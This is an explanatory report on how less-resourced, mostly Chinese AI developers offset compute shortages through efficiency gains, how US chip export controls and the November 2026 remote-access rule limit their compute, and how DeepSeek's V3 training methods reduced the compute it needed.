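# Sudden efficiency gains by less-resourced AI developers and the effect of compute export controls

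## What compute and efficiency mean, and who counts as less-resourced

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, whose best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. The companies with the most compute have usually had the most capable models, known as the frontier. In 2022 the United States began to cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, in part, Fortune (2026) reported, to preserve the American lead. Since then several developers with far less compute than the leading companies, most of them Chinese, have released models close to the frontier. Those releases started a debate over whether the chip controls work, and much of that debate is about how much a developer can do with the compute it has.

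### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text in small pieces (tokens, each a word or part of a word), measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

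Both consume arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do in a second. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, and its documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, gives the usual rules of thumb. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much, because working out the adjustments costs twice as much as making the prediction. Hence:

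training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An answer of a thousand tokens from the same model would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the developer would have to serve some 30 billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training. The largest companies do operate at that sort of scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula then counts only the active ones.)

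The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on research and development compute. Developers also use compute for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of final runs at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 23% and 12% for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). A developer short of chips can therefore run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, even if it still has enough for one large training run.

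### Why more compute has usually produced better models

Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a common form of this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Raising N or D shrinks one of the two fractions but requires more compute, since training compute is about 6ND. Returns diminish because each further reduction in error requires multiplying compute.

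Lower prediction error does not guarantee a more useful model, so evidence from tests of ability matters more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With release period and developer held constant, ten times more training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a model's score from 50% to about 69%. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while field-wide improvements in method were worth a factor of 7.5.

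Across all 809 models, not just those at the frontier, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores. The major developers also cut the compute needed to reach one fixed, fairly low score by a factor of 50. A developer's compute is thus a good guide to whether it can set the record, but not to how good any particular model will be. The data end in March 2025, and the study's measure of compute, 6ND, suits training on text better than the large-scale trial-and-error training that has since become common.

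### The factors of effective compute

Better methods act like more compute. If a new technique reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, adopting it is like having twice as many chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a method needs less compute to reach a given performance.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the path from money to performance in two steps. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts an investment i in dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance p:

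p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, and together they can cut costs quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The first step hides a further loss. Chips in a real training run never reach their peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization, typically 30–50% in large training runs by Epoch AI's reckoning. With utilization as a separate factor, and algorithmic efficiency treated as a simple multiplier, the chain becomes:

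effective compute = money × peak FLOP per dollar × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

Denain and Wu put the peak speed of the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assume it rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour and 30% utilization, a dollar buys roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the final training run of the 100-billion-parameter model above would cost around $11 million. At 15% utilization, it would cost twice that.

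Because the factors multiply, a gain in one can offset a shortfall in another. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. The leader's chips and its original methods are each set to 1, and effective compute is in arbitrary units.

| | Money ($ million) | Chip performance per dollar | Utilization | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 1 | 40% | 1 | 40 |
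| Follower with the leader's chips | 20 | 1 | 40% | 1 | 8 |
| Follower with restricted chips | 20 | 0.5 | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Follower with restricted chips and better software | 20 | 0.5 | 50% | 8 | 40 |
| Leader with the same better methods | 100 | 1 | 40% | 8 | 320 |

The chip restriction doubles the follower's disadvantage, from fivefold to tenfold. Better use of the chips reduces it to eightfold, and a method that needs an eighth of the compute eliminates it. If the leader then adopts that method, the follower is eightfold behind again, but it can still train any model that the leader could train at the outset.

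Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from it. Algorithmic efficiency has no obvious ceiling, but using one multiplier for every developer is a simplification. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a slower rate for the same years and attributed 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. If that is right, a small developer that copies a large developer's method gains less from it than the large developer did.

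### Which factors a chip control reaches

An export control first reduces chip performance per dollar. If buyers can legally get only slower chips, or must pay smugglers a premium for fast ones, each dollar buys fewer operations. A control can also limit how many chips are available at any price, and beyond that limit more money buys no more compute. The US restrictions also cover chipmaking equipment, as Epoch AI points out, which makes it harder for Chinese manufacturers to supply the missing chips.

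Utilization can also be lower. The H800 matched the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, then a leading chip, but had slower memory and slower connections between chips. Denain and Wu therefore assume a utilization of only 15–35% for training on the H800, which is below the usual range and would not show up in a comparison of peak speeds alone.

Export controls can affect training and inference differently. Inference, such as generating text, depends heavily on how fast a chip can read the model's parameters from memory, while training depends more on arithmetic speed. After the US tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market around this difference. The H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200, but very high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the H20 as arguably better than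 the H100 for inference. While the H20 was on sale, until April 2025, the controls held back Chinese training far more than inference.

Chip controls do not directly affect a company's money or its algorithmic efficiency. A published technique works as well in Hangzhou as in San Francisco, provided the chips there can run it. But the controls can also slow efficiency gains indirectly, because developers need compute to find out which techniques work, and experiments and other exploratory work take up most of their research compute. The stronger this effect is, the less developers can make up for a shortage of chips by finding more efficient methods.

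### Who counts as less-resourced

In this report, a less-resourced developer is one with several times less compute than the companies at the frontier. The definition does not depend on talent or the quality of the developer's models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the similar term "compute-poor" for developers with around ten times less compute than the frontier. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

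The dollar figures behind that comparison cover different periods. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. MiniMax's stock market listing filings show $142 million for research and development and $38 million for inference in the first three quarters, and Zhipu's show $183 million and $9 million in the first half. Scaled up to a full year, the two Chinese companies' combined spending is a little over $600 million, about an eleventh of Anthropic's. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of compute, since some companies pay more than others for the same chip performance.

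Chip counts, where available, avoid that problem. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts each company's chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. On this measure, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI had only about 100,000 at the end of 2023, and a company with that much two years later would have been well below the frontier's level. That level has kept rising since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

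The definition covers the leading Chinese AI companies and most developers of open-weight models, which are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. These two groups overlap heavily. Meta has published the weights of many models but doesn't count as less-resourced, because it had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Academic groups usually have even less compute than the less-resourced companies.

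Only the Chinese companies are targets of the US controls. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that the latest rules, which Washington announced on 16 November 2026, stop data centres abroad from using advanced AI chips to serve companies headquartered in China. US university laboratories and smaller European companies such as Mistral AI are short of compute mainly because they have less money, and Chinese companies often have that problem too. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first three quarters of 2025, while Anthropic had about $4.5 billion over the year, so MiniMax would have had far less compute even without the controls. The compute gap between an American and a Chinese company therefore can't all be attributed to the controls.

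Two releases drew wide public attention to the matter. On 20 January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1 at what appeared to be a small fraction of OpenAI's costs, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% a week later, according to *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* from the Washington think tank CSIS. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose early results matched those of frontier models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

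Neither release shows whether limiting compute prevents less-resourced developers from reaching a capability or only delays them, and if so, by how much. Limits prevent them if gains in the other factors never make up for the missing chips, and delay them if those gains come late. Moonshot expects a delay. It has been releasing a major model about every six months, and *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

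## How the US chip controls work and how much compute they withhold

Until November 2026, US export rules kept Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries. The rules have had gaps like this since they began in 2022. The US government has closed several, usually a year or more after companies started using them, and has twice loosened its limits on what Nvidia may sell. The amount of compute the controls withhold has therefore changed from year to year.

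The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces the rules. An exporter must get a licence from BIS before shipping a listed chip to China, and BIS has reviewed most such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. The rules also cover chips that never pass through the United States. The US claims authority over where Nvidia's most advanced chips go, for example, because TSMC in Taiwan uses American technology to make them.

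### October 2022: a limit on speed and links

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, summarise its test for chips. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions at once: its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second, and its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800. TPP is a measure of speed:

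TPP = 2 × multiply–accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit. Most chips run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so their TPP is roughly the same at each bit length. If it differs, the highest value counts.

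The controls restricted a chip only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could make a fast chip legal to export by slowing its links. It did this with the A100 and the H100, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP of 15,824. (Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.) The slower links lowered the utilization that Chinese developers could easily reach, though engineers can recover part of the loss by having the chips communicate and calculate at the same time.

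### October 2023 to January 2025

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links, with effect from 17 November 2023. A TPP of 4,800 alone was now enough to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 could no longer be legally sold in China without one. The revised rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 fell into the most restricted class if its density was 5.92 or more. Without this test, a supplier could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each below the TPP limit.

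A second class covered somewhat weaker chips, with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside this class, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Neither TPP nor density includes memory speed, so Nvidia could leave that high.

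The 2023 rule also covered Chinese-owned buyers outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there, wherever the company itself is located. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy H100s without a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the Chinese company.

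In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in leading AI chips. The controls limit bandwidth to 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package. Del Sozzo and colleagues say this generally permits the eight-year-old HBM2 standard and restricts everything newer. The limit does not apply to memory that the manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, so it had no effect on sales of the H20. It mainly hurts Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which need HBM for their own chips.

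The broadest rule never took effect in practice. In January 2025, the Biden administration's last month, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and approved data centres, and would have restricted exports of the parameters of some of the most advanced closed models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

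### The reversals over the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. In July the government said it would grant such licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

The policy change for the H200 was larger. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP of 15,824, but its memory is larger and faster. In December 2025 the US approved its sale to selected customers in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. BIS set out the terms on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now decides applications to export chips from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth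 below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

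The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips exported from a third country and for chips sent to a Chinese company's operations abroad. A Chinese company can therefore get an H200 approved more easily for Shanghai than for Singapore, which matters for tracing smuggled chips.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), described the decision as a willingness "to trade strict exclusion for managed access". How much compute this releases depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many chips Chinese companies buy. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated an upper bound by assuming that sales reach the 50% cap, which would raise China's total processing power more than 250% above its projected level for 2026. The think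 tank IFP estimated that with chips of the H200's generation, Chinese developers could build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, though training would cost roughly 50% more. Both are estimates of what the policy allows, not of how many chips China actually received.

The table gives the TPP of the main Nvidia chips and their status for sale to China. The B300's figure is the H200's multiplied by 3.54, the ratio Del Sozzo and colleagues give between the two chips.

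| Chip | TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | Unrestricted until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Unrestricted until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,824 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | Restricted, with a presumption of denial |

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries because BIS's definition of an export did not cover remote use, in which only data crosses the border. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

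The rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it instead of BIS, according to the agency's announcement (BIS, 2026).

The interim final rule's main provision regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the fullest of the law firms' accounts, explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A later change of use can also require a licence, for example if an operator in Thailand bought its chips for European customers and then rents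 them to a Chinese company.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or a little over 200 B300s. OpenAI had more than two thousand times that much at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would take nearly eight months to complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run in the previous section's example. A Chinese company below the threshold could still do small-scale research or adapt an existing model, but it could not train a competitive large model from scratch in a reasonable time.

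The rule counts data centres as one if a network joins them so that they share work and data as a single system, so a company might still rent from several unconnected sites, each below the threshold. This would be of little use for a large training run, whose chips have to exchange results constantly, but would work better for inference, since each site could serve its own users. The threshold and the way the rule adds up linked sites could both change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both.

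Data centres that already served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the full effect on Chinese developers will not show before then. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold there may end up in China. Exporters that file monthly reports need no licence to deliver to companies headquartered in the US. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia much as before, while a local competitor has to apply for a licence.

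The provisions on foundries concern chips that Chinese companies design themselves. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry cannot easily tell what a customer will do with a chip, so BIS presumes that advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise. When the designer is not on an approved list, the new rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent is based. The rule is meant to stop Chinese designers, or companies acting for them, from having a foreign factory make the AI chips that they cannot buy. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

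Suppliers reacted within weeks. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for such projects. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

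### Bills in Congress

BIS can reverse its rules as quickly as it issues them, as its decisions on the H20 and H200 showed. Congress is considering writing part of the policy into law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of bills on chip sales to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of passing.

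The most important of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (including the B300) and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months. Export license applications for those chips already face a presumption of denial, so the immediate change would be small. But the act would prevent the administration from loosening the rules for Blackwell during that time, as it did for the H200. The bills had not passed by 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that the act's sponsor, Jim Banks, was urging the Senate to act without delay.

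### How restricted compute still reached Chinese developers

Much of the American compute that Chinese developers have used since 2022 was legal when they got it. Export rules apply to shipments, so a chip that arrived before a rule took effect can keep running for years. Companies that bought A100s before the first rule, or H800s in the year after it, kept them. A tighter rule stops a stockpile from growing, but the chips already in it lose value only as newer ones outperform them.

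Nvidia's special models for China were the second route, and remote access was the third. Renting was not treated as an export, so the size of a Chinese company's foreign cluster was limited by money and by what operators could offer, and operators abroad could buy the newest chips. The legal position is not fully settled. The November 2026 rule includes statements about the status of earlier remote-access deployments, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements "significant but contestable".

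Chinese companies can still rent compute inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that they may also legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The new rule doesn't prevent this because it governs exports, re-exports and transfers of chips, and chips installed in the United States have not been exported.

Smuggling is the fourth route and the hardest to measure. Typically, a company in a third country buys the chips lawfully and passes them on. Nanos and colleagues estimate that smuggling has brought more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips into China. They use power because data centre capacity is measured that way. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run around 1.2 million H100s. Anthropic had about that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the smuggled chips are spread over many owners. The number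 of chips would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, or if many of the chips are newer models, which draw more power but also do much more computation.

The estimate comes from comparing how many chips leave the factories with how many turn up in data centres outside China. Most of the data behind it is private, but the firm has published a check based on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a product, while China records where the product was made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures.

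A mismatch like this does not prove smuggling, because two countries' figures normally differ somewhat and the customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. The price is stronger evidence. Shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit in 2026, about the price of a server full of AI chips and far above that of an ordinary one. Licensed H200s are an unlikely explanation, since the easier licences cover only exports from the United States.

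Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, which would draw perhaps 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The public statistics are evidence of a large flow of restricted chips, but they account for only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on the firm's private data, on earlier years, and on routes the statistics don't cover. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest of these routes is re-export from the United States itself.

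### The size of the compute gap

The simplest way to measure what the controls withhold is to compare the best chip that Americans can buy with the best that Nvidia may sell to China. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the chips' TPP and found a 23.6-fold gap when the H20 was the best legal chip. Approval of the H200 reduced the gap to 3.54-fold, the same as under the 2022 rule. These ratios overstate the difference for much training work, because the American chip in the comparison, the B300, reaches its highest TPP on 4-bit numbers, which are more common in inference.

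A buyer can also make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so performance per dollar matters more to a developer than the speed of each chip. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and offers 2.57 times as much as the H200. These ratios compare individual chips and don't account for how many China can get, by whatever route.

The most recent projections of total compute are in *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026. They compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what those firms rent abroad. Rhodium models two opposite policies. In the transactional scenario, the US lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the large US cloud companies, where the government can monitor it. In the strict scenario, the US enforces its controls on remote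 access and smuggling and also withdraws the licences for the H200. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on whether China succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement would double the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027, from 6x to 12x. If American compute is about the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms would have about 40% less in 2027 under strict enforcement than under the transactional policy. By 2030 they would have about 70% less if Chinese chip factories do badly, but only 40% less if they do well. The controls therefore help the US most if China cannot make its own chips.

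CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, made chips with about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and will make 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about its factories. Del Sozzo and colleagues nevertheless doubt that any gap will last long. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. That precedent applies to the long run, once a rival has learned to build the machines. Rhodium's figures for 2030 differ greatly depending on whether China learns to do this within four years.

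Rhodium expects a mixture of the two policies, because the White House is divided and worries about Chinese retaliation. The projections compare countries, not developers. The compute gap between a single Chinese company and its American rivals could be smaller than the national gap if a few companies hold most of China's compute, or much larger if many companies share it.

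## How software reduces the compute a model needs

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, when the largest companies had clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the company's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues, reports that DeepSeek's network design could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand. That paper and the earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describe how DeepSeek reduced the work its chips had to do and the time they sat idle. Some of the methods save compute in training and others in inference.

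### Mixture-of-experts

V3 is a stack of 61 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately and holds most of the parameters. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

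Most of V3's layers have 256 such experts, plus one that every token uses. For each token, the router scores all 256 and picks the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which cuts the compute for both training and inference to about an eighteenth of what a dense model of the same total size would need.

A dense model of that size would also perform better, so the eighteenfold figure overstates the saving. Zhao and colleagues instead compare V3 with existing dense models. Training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, against 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen-72B and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B. That is a 1.6-fold saving over Qwen and a nearly tenfold saving over Llama, but V3 also had newer training data and other improvements. Moonshot isolated the effect better in experiments for Kimi K2, the predecessor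 of K3, by adding experts while holding compute fixed. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), this consistently lowered the model's error, and Moonshot gave K2 384 experts per layer.

The main drawback is memory use. The chips must hold all the experts, because the next token may need any of them. At 8 bits per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes available on a server with eight H800s. DeepSeek processes users' prompts on groups of 32 H800s, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Mixture-of-experts reduces the need for arithmetic speed but increases the need for memory, which TPP does not measure.

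The router can also send too many tokens to a few experts. Other chips must then wait for the chips that hold those experts, and the experts that receive few tokens get little training. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. V3 relies mainly on an adjustable bonus for each expert, which is used only to choose experts. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises that of every underloaded one.

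### Latent attention

When a model generates text, its attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the software stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Each layer has many attention heads that make these comparisons in parallel (128 in V3), and each head normally has its own keys and values. The stored keys and values, called the KV cache, grow with the length of the text. The chip has to read the whole cache for every new token, which makes inference depend even more on memory speed.

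Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in 2024, stores a compressed version. From a token's internal representation h, the model calculates a much shorter vector c, and it rebuilds the keys k and values v from c when it needs them:

c = W₁h,  k = W₂c,  v = W₃c

The three W's are matrices that the model learns in training. The cache holds only c and a short vector for the token's position, and all the heads share both. V3's cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, against 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, which already use a simpler form of compression. The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama, so the same chips can serve more users at once with V3. However, V3 has to do extra arithmetic to rebuild the keys and values. The method saves memory in inference but does little to reduce the compute needed for the main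 training run.

V3 also uses a second method to speed up inference. An extra layer predicts the token after next, and the main model checks that prediction while it produces its own next token. Zhao and colleagues report that 80–90% of the predictions are right and that the method generates text 1.8 times as fast. However, it slightly reduces the total number of tokens the system can produce across all users.

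### 8-bit training

Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers at the time. Training in 8 bits can nearly double a chip's speed and saves memory, but 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range and are less precise. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fits within that range. A single extreme value can then push most of the others so close to zero that they lose their precision.

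DeepSeek instead scaled the numbers in small groups, using groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters, so an extreme value affected only its own group. The H800 also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept the attention calculations, the router and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision.

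To check 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. The larger model was similar to V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so one such run would have taken about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The 8-bit and 16-bit runs needed for a comparison would together have used about 8% as much compute as V3's own training. That is a lot for a company short of chips to use on testing one of several methods.

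In practice the gain in speed is less than twofold, because part of the work stays at higher precision.

### Working around slow links

The H800's links to the other chips in its server carry 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 on the H100. The slower links particularly handicap mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so every token had to travel to the chips that held its eight experts, and the results had to travel back. Communication took about as long as calculation, so the chips would have been idle about half the time if they had done one after the other.

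DeepSeek's solution, DualPipe, has each chip calculate with one batch of text while the data of another is in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. Each token's data crosses the slow connection to each of those servers only once, then spreads over the faster links inside the server.

DualPipe needs memory for two copies of the parameters, and up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication instead of calculation. The engineers wrote some code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, to keep communication from interfering with calculation. The chips still spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step waiting for one another.

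### The speed V3's chips reached

DeepSeek published enough figures to work out how well it used its chips. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The company reports 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is 1.0 × 10¹⁰ seconds of work by one chip. Dividing the FLOP by the seconds gives about 327 trillion FLOP per second per chip. This is 33% of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion, and 17% of its 8-bit speed, about 1,979 trillion. V3's training used 8-bit numbers for some of the work and 16-bit or more precise numbers for the rest, so a fair figure is between 17% and 33%.

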